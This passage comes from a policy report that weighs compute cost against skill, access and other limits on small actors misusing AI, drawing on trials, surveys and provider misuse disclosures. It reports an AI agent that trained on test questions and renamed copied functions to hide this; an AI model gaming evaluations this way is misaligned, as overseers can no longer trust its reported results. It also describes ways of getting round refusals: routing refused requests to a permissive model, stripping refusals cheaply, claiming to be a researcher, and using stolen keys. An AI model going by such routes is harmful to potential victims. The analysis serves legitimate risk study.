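| Chance that a failed run ends the attack | Eventual success at 10% per run | Eventual success at 65% per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 36% | 90% |
| 50% | 18% | 79% |

Even with free compute, the weaker model's chance of success against an alert defender would not rise above 18%, because the attacker runs out of attempts before running out of money. Whether repeated attempts on one chosen target succeed then depends on the attacker's ability and stealth.

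An attacker who will accept any target can instead move to another network each time a defender intervenes. The average number of runs per target is 1/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*), and dividing that by the chance of success against each target gives 1/*p* runs per successful attack, so the detection rate cancels out. Better detection protects the organisation that has it, but the attacker still pays an average of $500 per success, as long as there are more networks to try and being noticed carries no further penalty.

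Compute does limit how many runs this attacker can make. With $10,000 it could buy 200 runs and expect about 20 successes, and halving the price per run would double both numbers. But each run has to begin inside a network, so the attacker would also need access to the additional targets. If it had access to only 50 poorly defended networks, cheaper inference would soon stop helping.

Fraud works in much the same way. Suppose a gang spends $10,000 on inference, using Kimi K3 to hold conversations that produce 20,000 tokens each. At the hosted price for output, each conversation costs about $0.30, so the gang can afford about 33,000. If one person in 500 pays, it finds about 67 victims. Halving the price would bring that to about 133. But if the gang's bank accounts can receive only 80 payments before the banks close them, the cheaper inference adds 13 victims instead of 66.

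Choosing a cheaper model would have saved more. DeepSeek V4-Pro's run in AISI's test cost about a thirty-ninth as much as GLM-5.2's. If the same ratio held for persuasive messages, a gang using GLM-5.2 could cut its inference bill by 97% by switching, even if chip prices stayed the same. Most fraud operations of this kind probably run out of bank accounts or contact details long before token costs matter, though a very large one that earns a few cents per conversation might not.

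Running a model more times helps much less when the harm depends on a single project. Someone planning one attack might ask 1,000 questions and get 2,000-token answers, which would cost $30 in output, so halving the price would make no difference. They also couldn't easily use a thousand alternative answers, because finding the right one may require a laboratory, and polling many copies of gpt-oss did not help it troubleshoot.

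The third premise therefore holds well for harms that someone has to accomplish once, and less well for harms that grow with repetition. Cheap inference lets an attacker with even a weak model make more attempts on targets that are poorly defended and easy to replace.

### Size as an obstacle

The size of a model like Kimi K3 keeps it off home computers, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* notes that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving it. But that doesn't make the model safe to publish, because a safety property would have to hold for everyone with the weights, including an unscrupulous host with a data centre. One such host could run the model for all its customers, even those without the hardware to run it themselves.

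Ordinary technical progress is also shrinking the hardware obstacle. The number of cards needed fell from 32 to eight between two generations of Nvidia hardware, and compression reduces it further. Developers are also getting more ability out of fewer weights, so a future model with Kimi K3's skills could be smaller.

Model size still matters, because it pushes most users towards hosted services, where somebody can read the requests and close the account, and makes a private copy of the largest models a significant expense for a lone offender. Whether this protects anybody depends on the hosts. If all of them refused dangerous work, the price of a private cluster would become a real barrier for individuals and small groups, though a fall in chip prices would weaken it. As long as one host accepts the work, the actor can pay $15 per million tokens and doesn't need hardware that can hold the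 1.56-terabyte model.

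## Skill and engineering knowledge as a constraint

Using a capable model through a host costs $15 per million tokens and takes hardly any technical skill. Building or changing a model requires skilled people, and if a small actor runs short of anything before compute, it will most likely be those people.

### Where the skill is needed

A large training run takes the rarest skill. Engineers have to choose a design based on small experiments, keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, and work out what went wrong when training fails. Few people have done this, and their employers keep most of what they learned secret. Preparing data takes less specialised knowledge but a lot of judgement, because a bad dataset still produces a model, just a worse one. Someone fine-tuning a model starts from one that already works and can use published software. Running a model on a rented cluster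 takes ordinary system administration skills, while using a hosted service only requires typing.

The need for skill falls as you go down this list, partly because mistakes cost less. The final training run for DeepSeek-V3 cost about $5.6 million, so the team could not afford to get it wrong many times. Volkov removed a model's refusals for under $2.50. At that price, someone with $5,000 could make 2,000 attempts, and trial and error would make up for much of their lack of knowledge.

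Trial and error works there because anyone can see whether a model still refuses. Judging its scientific advice takes an expert.

### What AI researchers said they lacked

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked American AI researchers in June and July 2022 what limited their work. It published the answers in *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023). *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) used the same survey to compare universities with companies.

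The researchers had email addresses for 27,172 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, and for 3,894 people in technical AI jobs. Of these, 410 completed the survey and 123 answered part of it. Two-thirds of those who finished worked at universities and 29% in industry. Only 17 worked for companies with fewer than 50 employees, the group most similar to the small company in this argument.

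| Question | Talent | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it very or extremely important to your most significant project? | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| What would you spend money on first if your project's budget doubled? | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |

The budget question is a better test of what limits researchers than a rating of importance, because it covers what they would add next. A laboratory can rate talent as essential and already have plenty of it. Respondents had also rejected and abandoned projects for lack of researchers or data more often than for lack of compute. However, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute.

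Heavy users of compute were the exception. Researchers whose largest projects had used more chip-hours worried more about getting enough compute in future, and academics at the top of the range worried most. Heavy users also changed their plans more often for lack of compute, and CSET found them more likely to make compute their top priority if given a bigger budget. This fits the first premise, that compute is a serious obstacle for anyone trying to work near the frontier.

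The survey is weak evidence about small and malicious actors, even apart from the fact that fewer than 2% of the people on the mailing lists responded. AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024) suggests that academics with little compute had already settled into projects that need little. People who long ago gave up on work that needs more compute may not notice that the shortage is holding them back.

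The respondents were also legitimate researchers, who can advertise a job and describe the project to applicants. A criminal group can't, so the survey probably understates how hard it is for such a group to find staff. But the respondents were trying to discover something new, and a group that only wants to adapt a published model doesn't need staff as skilled as theirs. Nothing in the survey indicates which of these differences has the larger effect.

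The survey's date also matters, because the researchers answered before ChatGPT came out and before the large rise in training costs. While 59% strongly agreed that compute had driven the past decade's progress, only 40% expected the same of the next decade. In 2023 CSET still said that growth in the largest models' computing needs was slowing. The cost of the most expensive training run has since risen about tenfold. Musser, the 2023 report's lead author, urged AI commentators to make policy proposals that suit the whole field and not just "a few important but anomalous language models". That was reasonable advice for AI policy in general, but this report's question is about those anomalous models.

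### Chips without the team, and a team without the chips

Meta, one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, released Llama 4 in April 2025. Critics widely dismissed it as a dud, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). Two months after the release, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new research unit. *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025) describes the deal as a push to revive the company's AI work. Fortune (2025) reported on an internal memo that named 11 leading researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some offers reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares.

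The new unit released Muse Spark in April 2026, and *Life After Llama* reports that it placed fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the company rebuilt its pre-training methods over nine months and can now reach Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta derived this figure itself from a series of small models.

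If algorithms improve sixfold a year, keeping pace with the field would account for a factor of six in the tenfold gain between the two releases, leaving a factor of about two for the new staff's rebuild. But keeping pace also takes skill. Someone has to work out which ideas matter and make them work at scale, and the old Meta had apparently stopped doing that well. Meta was also committing hundreds of billions of dollars to new infrastructure, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of talent. Even so, it shows that a company with an enormous supply of chips could fall behind and think it worth spending billions on people.

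DeepSeek had skill and money, but its access to advanced chips was limited. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a 2024 interview with the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explains that the hedge fund High-Flyer paid for all of DeepSeek's work and that the company had no plans to raise money elsewhere. Liang said that money had never been a problem and that his difficulty was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China. His team was skilled. It had already cut its prices far enough to start a price war among Chinese developers, and it completed V3's cheap final training run later that year.

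DeepSeek's case shows that a good team can run short of compute, but it is weak evidence of what cheaper compute would do. Halving the price of chips would not have solved DeepSeek's problem if nobody could legally sell it the chips it wanted.

At a later fundraising meeting, Liang argued that every new industry is short of talent at first, but that the shortage ends within two or three years because people learn the skills quickly (transcript published by The Low Down). He already had a strong team, which may have influenced his view, and Meta's spending suggests that the best researchers were still scarce in 2025. He is more likely to be right about the ordinary engineering that adaptation requires.

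Whether compute or skill is scarcer depends on the actor. A start-up with twelve good engineers resembles DeepSeek and could use more chips immediately. An extremist group with wealthy backers is more like Meta, with money but no team, except that it can't recruit openly. A lone individual has neither the money nor the team for frontier training, but needs very little of either to download an altered model. Training more engineers helps the start-up directly. It may also help the extremist group a little, because the number of engineers willing to work for such a group grows with the profession if their share stays constant.

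### Skill as something one can buy

The main objection to treating skill as a lasting barrier is that the skill no longer has to come from a person. Free software now removes a model's refusals without a researcher's help, and similar packages exist for harder work. *AutoTrainess* (2026) presents an interface that organises post-training, the stage of development after pre-training, so that an AI agent can do it more reliably. An agent is a model that can work for hours or days, writing and running code and using the results to decide what to do next.

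In March 2026, AI agents were still mediocre at post-training models. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a small pre-trained model and ten hours on one H100, and asked it to raise the model's score on a test. The agent had to find its own data and write its own training code. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the versions tuned by the models' own developers scored 51.1%. The agent's gain is less impressive than it looks, because putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the average to 18.1% without any further training.

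Agents did better on some narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to call software functions correctly 89% of the time, against 67% for Google's own tuned version. Renting the chip cost at most $30. The agent had to improve performance on only one test, whereas Google wanted a model that was good at many things. A malicious actor would probably also want a single skill, so this result is more worrying than the average. But function calling can be scored automatically and mostly depends on getting a format right. On graduate-level science questions, the best agent-trained Gemma scored 33%, only two points above Google's version and eight above guessing.

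The agents that did well were all closed models. GLM-5, the best open-weight agent, scored 13.9%, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 7.2%, slightly below what the models it was training scored without its changes. In March, an actor who wanted an AI agent that could do this engineering well therefore had to rent one from a company that could refuse the work. That may not offer much protection, because training a model to be better at science or programming looks like an ordinary job.

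An unskilled customer would also have trouble checking the agent's work. Rank and colleagues set up an audit, which flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs for training on test questions or close copies of them. In one, the agent had renamed functions in copied problems, which made the copying harder to see. A customer who didn't know how to run such an audit would have seen an excellent score without realising that the model had memorised the answers.

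By the summer, engineering was largely no longer a problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. For each paper, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented chips, and the original authors graded the result as conference reviewers would. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Instead, the agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines themselves and needed human help with only one software bug.

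The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas but dropped them after small, inconclusive tests. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the same faults the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a bigger budget would probably not have helped. A run on one of the questions with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

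The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. More importantly, it offers limited reassurance because most misuse doesn't require publishable research. An actor who wants to adapt a model by known methods needs the part of the work that the agents completed. Poor judgement would hurt this actor mainly where no automatic score shows whether the project is going well.

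Where such a score exists, the newest agents can match a professional team. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight chips, to work on Qwen3-4B-Base, a pre-trained model with 4 billion weights. The agents could use public data, but they could not consult a stronger model and got no research advice from people. After 104 hours, their model averaged 67.3 on six kinds of task, such as mathematics and coding, against 66.5 for the version that Qwen's developers released for general use. On a second set of questions, which the agents didn't know existed, their model scored 48.2 and Qwen's scored 47.9.

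This is a big advance on the March results, though not all of it came from better agents. The team used 3,086 chip-hours, about 300 times what Rank and colleagues allowed for each model. People also built the agents' environment, including starter code that, when run unchanged, produced about two-fifths of the eventual gain on the tests the agents could see. Much of the public data consisted of answers that other people had generated with stronger models. The developers' reasoning version of the same model scored 80.5, well above anything the agents produced.

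People have to build the environment only once, and Zhou and colleagues describe it as open, so others may be able to reuse it. The agents are harder to copy because Opus 5.5 is a closed model. If open-weight models trail on this work by the four to seven months seen elsewhere, an open-weight model could do the same work in the first half of 2027, but it may take longer because open models tend to fall further behind on long tasks.

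### When chips become the larger part of the bill

When an agent replaces an engineer, the developer pays for computing instead of a wage. Zhou and colleagues' campaign cost about $11,800. The agents' inference accounted for $1,074 of that, or 9%, and the rest went to renting chips at $3.49 an hour.

The agents also spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs to finish, while chips sat idle for lack of an agent less than 1% of the time. More chips would have sped up the work, but more engineers would hardly have helped. This reverses the example of the $50,000 budget, where the engineer was the scarce input and the chips were almost free.

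Suppose agents could do the job in that example for $11,800, the cost of this campaign, instead of the $50,100 it cost with a human engineer. Of the 10,000 would-be offenders with budgets spread evenly up to $100,000, another 3,830 could then afford it. If the price of all compute halved after that, 590 more could afford it, compared with only 25 when a human did the work. Cheaper compute therefore matters over 20 times as much once agents do the engineering, but still less than the switch to agents itself.

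Renting chips would cost much more for a bigger model. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its weights for each token, 26 times as many as the model in the experiment. If chip-hours rose in proportion, a similar campaign would cost about $280,000 in rent, while the bill for the agents might stay near $1,000. Halving the price of chips would then save $140,000. Holding all of Kimi K3's weights in memory would raise the rent further. Nearly every individual and most criminal groups would find that too expensive, so compute cost would be the barrier that stops them.

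Two things weaken this conclusion. Kimi K3 has already been through post-training, so an attacker would not have to repeat the whole process. The attacker could also wait for the next published model, as small actors can with most improvements.

The returns to extra compute also fall quickly. The four agents scored about 50 after spending $1,100, about 60 after $2,400, and 66 after $10,300. Beyond $2,400, each doubling of spending added only about three points. An actor satisfied with a score of 60 could stop at less than a quarter of the full spending, so halving the price of chips would save that actor much less than the total bill suggests. Zhou and colleagues think the clearest limit was a shortage of different ideas, because the four agents were copies of one model and settled on the same approach within the first hour. More chips would have let them try that approach faster but would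 not necessarily have given them a better one.

The agents also relied on tests that could mark answers automatically. They were good at spotting training examples with the wrong format or length, but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. In mathematics and coding, the tests would reveal if a model had learned too many mistakes. A program can't mark laboratory advice, so extra compute would only help the agents reinforce the mistakes, and the person paying for the chips would need enough expertise to notice them.

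## From a working model to actual harm

A person who can't judge a model's answers may act on a wrong one and fail. The other obstacles between getting an answer and hurting someone depend on the kind of harm. Making a biological weapon takes materials and laboratory skill. A hacker needs a way into a network and usually a way to make money once inside. Someone planning a stabbing doesn't need a model. The third premise, that something other than compute runs out first, therefore needs a separate test for each kind of harm.

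### Uplift and tacit knowledge

Uplift is the help a model gives beyond other available means, and it can be trivial or decisive. If a student could find a laboratory method in a textbook in an hour and a model supplies it in a minute, the uplift is only the 59 minutes saved. But if the student's cells keep dying and the model identifies the cause from a photograph, the experiment may succeed only because of the model, since a textbook can't diagnose that particular dish.

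Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing. Cell biologists can see at a glance whether a culture is healthy and open a dish without letting bacteria in. A beginner can read instructions for both and still get them wrong for weeks.

Most projects have several steps, and the project fails if any one of them does. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing them all is

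$$P=p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_n$$

Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of success at each of five laboratory steps, which gives about a 3% chance of completing all five. A model that raises each step to 70% raises the total to about 17%, more than five times as high. If there is also a sixth step that the model doesn't help with, such as obtaining a controlled material unnoticed, and it has a 2% chance of success, the total rises only from 0.06% to 0.34%. Small gains at many steps can multiply into a large relative gain, but a single very difficult step keeps the total low, and that step also has the most room for improvement.

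### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured uplift in a real laboratory. They randomly split 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods, into two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their outer safety filters switched off.

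For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone for four hours a day on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. Staff told them the goal of each task, and the participants had to find a method and choose the materials themselves. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

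| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Central tasks, as the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Central tasks, as experts and forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Central tasks, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

In the trial's main result, four people in the AI group finished, compared with five in the other group. This gives no sign that AI helped novices finish, but it is also weak evidence that AI didn't help. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

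After seeing the data, they therefore pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could range from a moderate handicap to well over a doubling, though some benefit is more likely than none. The AI group also made more partial progress. At 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded, and its members learned to grow cells about six days sooner.

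Getting better at one task helped little while another remained difficult. In the internet group, 55.3% grew cells but only 6.6% completed the central tasks. If everyone in that group had grown cells, the completion rate could have risen to about 12%, assuming success at one task was unrelated to success at the others. It would have risen less if the people who failed at growing cells were also worse at the other tasks.

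Compute was a trivial expense. The heaviest user consumed 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks, which would cost $21 at Kimi K3's hosted price for output. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so more inference probably wouldn't have helped. This evidence is only suggestive, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

The AI group lacked the knowledge to tell good answers from bad ones. On the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The group ordered its materials sooner than the internet group but chose the right ones about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because they could watch someone do the work. Video may also explain why more than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, which the researchers had expected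 to be hard to learn without a mentor.

The trial supplied an equipped laboratory and the right materials, which a malicious novice would have to obtain without attracting attention. Hong and colleagues also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. In other respects a real offender would have it easier, because the trial gave participants only eight weeks and barred them from studying at home or asking other people for help.

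### What a 2025 trial can't show about later models

The upper limit of 2.62 applies to these users working with mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case, and mention newer biology systems that make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences. Better models should eliminate sequence errors, but avoiding contaminated dishes also takes manual skill, which a model's advice can't replace. If later models remove only the sequence errors, lack of manual skill will limit more of the people who try.

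Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the size of any change is unknown.

The trial is more informative about open-weight models, which have trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. If that lag also holds for biology, by mid-2026 anyone could download a model about as good as those in the trial and remove its refusals. The trial gives a rough idea of how much such a model would have helped a novice, but it becomes less informative with each new release.

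### Groups that already have scientists

People with scientific training might also attempt this. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that expected the end of the world, had tens of thousands of followers, including some with degrees in chemistry, medicine and biology from leading universities. Most estimates put its wealth in the hundreds of millions of dollars. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread biological agents, but it is not known to have killed anyone that way. In one attempt it released a harmless strain.

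Aum's chemical attacks killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, where thousands more were injured. But Aum had wanted to kill far more people. Its expensive plant for making nerve agent in bulk never worked as planned, and the group rushed the subway attack because it expected a police raid.

Aum could have paid for all the inference its scientists might have used. The group seems to have been short of practical experience with these agents, ways to test its work in secret and, at the end, time. Its history therefore supports the third premise for well-funded groups.

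The Aum case is much weaker evidence that AI would not have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people get more from a model than novices do, because they ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. Aum's chemists and doctors could have checked a model's suggestions about why a process was failing. A group like Aum might gain more from a good model than any participant in the trial did, but the price of compute would still make no difference to it.

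The five biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 also involved trained people. All were working scientists, and Anthropic did not accuse them of intending harm. It identified about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days of use, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable, so we can't infer from them how many untrained people tried and gave up.

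The obstacle for these scientists was permission. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, describes an intermediary that gave researchers in an unsupported region access to Claude. Whenever Claude refused a request, the service passed it to a more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, and the operator came back under new identities. In another case, Anthropic's filters blocked a bird flu researcher from its more capable models, and the researcher spent several weeks using weaker ones. Cheaper chips would have changed neither case, but an open-weight model without refusals would have removed the obstacle in both. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that the kind of monitoring Anthropic used to find these cases is harder when people run a model on their own hardware.

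### Hacking by one person

Hacking requires no laboratory, and a model can do much of the work itself by running commands on a computer. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group that had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), the group connected Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to openly available security-testing software. The agent then carried out successive stages of the attack, choosing each next step itself. The group used 30 attack techniques, about as many as each of dozens of users whom Anthropic rated as medium risk, but it stood out because it had linked its techniques into a single automated operation.

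A state-sponsored group is not a small actor, but during 2026 Anthropic found individuals and criminals working in much the same way, some of them using free software that reproduces most of this setup.

| Case | Actor | Model | Part played by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, disclosed in November 2025 | Suspected state-sponsored group | Claude | Anthropic reports no shortage |
| Attacks on European political organisations, spring 2026 | One French-speaking activist | Claude | Ran for a month on stolen access |
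| Data theft and extortion, 2026 | Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Claude | Used one victim's access for about three weeks |
| Attacks on AI companies, 2026 | A Russian-speaking criminal | Claude | Switched to victims' access, but wanted a better model |

The activist is the clearest example of a small actor. Working alone, this person attacked 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. They took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and then built a site where anyone could look up people affiliated with the movement they opposed. Anthropic says that hacking campaigns on this scale would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. The company has an interest in portraying its models as powerful, but also in not being the reason an attack succeeded. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025)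 had already described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written.

Hacking therefore requires much less skill than it did, and the stolen access suggests that compute could now be a barrier instead. Companies that build software on Claude identify themselves with digital keys, and anyone who copies a key can use the model at the owner's expense. Stealing a resource to get around a shortage is one of the economists' four signs that an input is binding.

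Anthropic does not report how many tokens the activist used. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on an Opus model costs $85. At that rate, one run for each of the 42 targets would have cost about $3,600, and ten runs each about $36,000. A lone individual might be able to pay the first sum but probably not the second, so free compute may have allowed a larger campaign than this person could have paid for.

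But even if tokens were free for every customer, the activist would have had good reason to steal keys. The activist mixed their requests with those of the keys' owners so that the traffic looked ordinary. An attacker who pays for an account gives the provider payment details and loses access when the provider notices the abuse.

Black-market prices also suggest that criminals aren't desperate for compute. Fraudulent resellers attract customers by offering access to Claude at a discount. If criminals were desperate, resellers could charge more than the official price. Buyers may simply want to save money, and some of them live in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service.

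The Russian-speaking criminal, who already had stolen keys, attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt to reach the model failed. Given that effort, the criminal evidently expected more from a better model than from extra hours on the current one.

In most of these operations, people still chose the targets, reviewed what they had stolen and decided how to profit from it. Anthropic observes that AI lowers the cost of an attack and leaves the payoff largely unchanged, so targets that criminals used to ignore become worth attacking. Cheaper inference would tend to add more such targets. The third premise is weaker here than for biological weapons, because a hacker who will accept any target can use extra compute to reach more victims.

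It's hard to tell how common such attackers are. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, and their rating measures how worrying an account's activity was, not whether an attack succeeded. They also found only a weak link between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the rating. This fits the view that skill matters less than it used to, but differences in skill might matter less anyway among people who all use the same capable model.

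Most of the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malicious software. Only 54 used it to move through a network after breaking in, the kind of work Kimi K3 attempted in AISI and CAISI's simulation. Many attackers were evidently not yet using a model for the later stages, even though Claude could do some of that work.

### Fraud and the limits of volume

Fraud requires a less capable model but more repetition. Anthropic (2025) lists cases that include a bot for romance scams, a service that sold artificial identities and a shop for stolen card details. Bengio and colleagues consider the criminal use of AI-generated content well documented, but found little systematic data on how common it is or how much damage it does. Such cases don't show how much fraud would grow if tokens became cheaper.

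The invented gang described earlier ran out of bank accounts before it ran out of money for inference. Criminals are now automating the work of getting accounts too. The Russian-speaking criminal used bots and paid services to get past identity checks and stockpile verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. If such accounts become plentiful, a gang's next limit could well be its inference bill, and the price of compute would matter more than it does today.

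More output doesn't automatically mean more victims. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but most of the articles that Anthropic examined drew little visible response from readers. Anthropic shut the operation down early, so the sites might have found an audience if they had run longer. Still, the agency had far more trouble attracting readers than producing text. Fraudsters also need attention and trust, which they can't get just by generating more text.

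### Planning violence

An ordinary shooting, stabbing or bombing doesn't require a capable model. A model might help someone choose a target, learn how to avoid the police or keep up their resolve, but that would take only a few long conversations, which would cost a dollar or two, or nothing on a free service.

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, which works with technology companies against terrorist use of their services, had counted more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people used AI as an operational assistant. It links these cases to more than 70 deaths, and they involved at least 11 AI tools.

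The count shows that attackers use these systems, but it doesn't measure uplift, which would require knowing what each attacker would have done without AI. Almost every recent plot probably involved a search engine, yet few people would conclude that search engines caused them. A link to 70 deaths leaves open whether the AI's help made an attack deadlier, made it happen sooner or changed nothing. The total will also rise as AI use becomes more common, even if AI never makes an attack more likely to succeed.

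Other weaknesses make the count too low. Cases become public through arrests and trials, months or years after the events. An attacker who used a model on a home computer may leave no record that investigators can find, while a company that hosts a model can give them the conversation. The count therefore probably misses a larger share of the people who use altered open-weight models than of those who use commercial chatbots.

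Tech Against Terrorism has also tried to measure uplift more directly, by putting requests for help with terrorism to 27 models and comparing the answers with what a competent person could find online in a similar time. About a third of nearly 2,500 answers gave real help beyond an ordinary search. When the person asking claimed to be a researcher instead of stating a harmful purpose, the share of requests that the models answered rose from 17% to 42%. Many attackers would therefore not need an altered model, because they could easily lie about their purpose. But the test graded only written answers, and Hong and colleagues' trial shows how much can go wrong when a novice tries to act on them.

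Weapons with complex hardware are harder to build from text. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group already had hardware and expertise, and it ran several copies of Claude at once, each with a different job. It test-fired one rocket and within hours was asking Claude why the test had failed. Cheaper compute would have saved the group money on software work, which was already quick, but each new version would still have needed a rocket and somewhere to launch it.

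### Whether terrorists will adopt AI

In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) doubt that the technology will transform terrorism. They argue that many predicted threats come from imagining the worst case and have little basis in what terrorists have done. They point out that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, easy to get, reliable and simple to adapt, and have mostly avoided sophisticated inventions. Aum Shinrikyo's expensive failures suggest that this preference might be sensible.

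Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of this reasoning but reaches the opposite conclusion, that altered open-weight models look like a technology terrorists should want by the sceptics' own criteria. These models are now free to download, and small ones run on a home computer. Anyone can adapt them to their purposes, and no company can read the conversations or close the account.

This reply is weakest on reliability. An altered model will answer every request, but a novice can't tell which answers are wrong. Mistakes are rare and easy to spot in answers to simple questions about places, timetables or wording, but they accumulate over a long technical project, as they did for the participants who ordered the wrong materials. The reply is therefore persuasive for attacks that terrorists already know how to carry out, and much less so for unconventional weapons.

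The two sides also mean different things by adoption. Glazzard and colleagues are mainly asking whether AI will change what terrorists can do. Tech Against Terrorism's count would include someone who used a chatbot to prepare an attack but still chose a knife or a vehicle. Broekaret and Clarke reject alarmist accounts of terrorists' use of AI, but still think that tools which make an attack easier to plan are especially useful to people inspired by al-Qaeda or the Islamic State, who often act without an organisation and so have nobody else to ask. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and that propaganda and recruitment will be among its most important uses.

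If they are right, AI companies may be focusing on the wrong attacks. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges the companies to give conventional terrorism about the same priority as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and to hire specialists in it. Each conventional attack kills fewer people but requires far less of what small actors lack.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center, focuses on rarer and larger attacks. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack. The title implies that such an attack has not yet happened, which is consistent with the 70 deaths counted by Tech Against Terrorism because that count covers plots and attacks of every kind. The paper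 ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the attack may happen.

The price of compute matters little in this dispute. If the sceptics are right, most terrorists will keep to familiar methods however cheap chips become. If Tech Against Terrorism is right, the model a terrorist would want is already free and runs on a computer that many people own. Cheaper chips would matter more to a terrorist group that wanted to attack computer networks, because it could afford more attempts, as a criminal gang could.

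## What cheaper compute would change, and which controls follow

Over the long run, compute has become cheaper while published models have improved, so it is hard to tell how much each change has helped offenders. Two thought experiments separate the effects. The first supposes that compute becomes free but nobody publishes new weights, and the second that compute stays at today's price and companies keep publishing them.

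### Free compute and no new weights

If anyone could use as many chips as they liked for free, Kimi K3 and every other published model would still be online, but no developer would release another.

A lone individual would mainly gain privacy, since anyone could run their own copy of Kimi K3 instead of sending requests to a host that can read them. That would help an offender hide, but someone asking 1,000 questions about a single attack would save only about $30. A hacker would gain more, because every extra attempt would be free.

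Some hackers already get nearly free compute by using stolen keys, whose owners pay for it. That was enough for the French-speaking activist to get into at least 14 political organisations, but the Russian-speaking criminal still looked for a better model.

If chips were free, a criminal group could cheat or attack more people until it ran out of bank accounts or ways into networks. It could also afford capability training, because it would no longer pay perhaps $280,000 in chip rent to have AI agents train a model of Kimi K3's size. The group would still need agents good enough to do the training, which so far have been closed models, and a task that a program can grade, such as a hacking puzzle.

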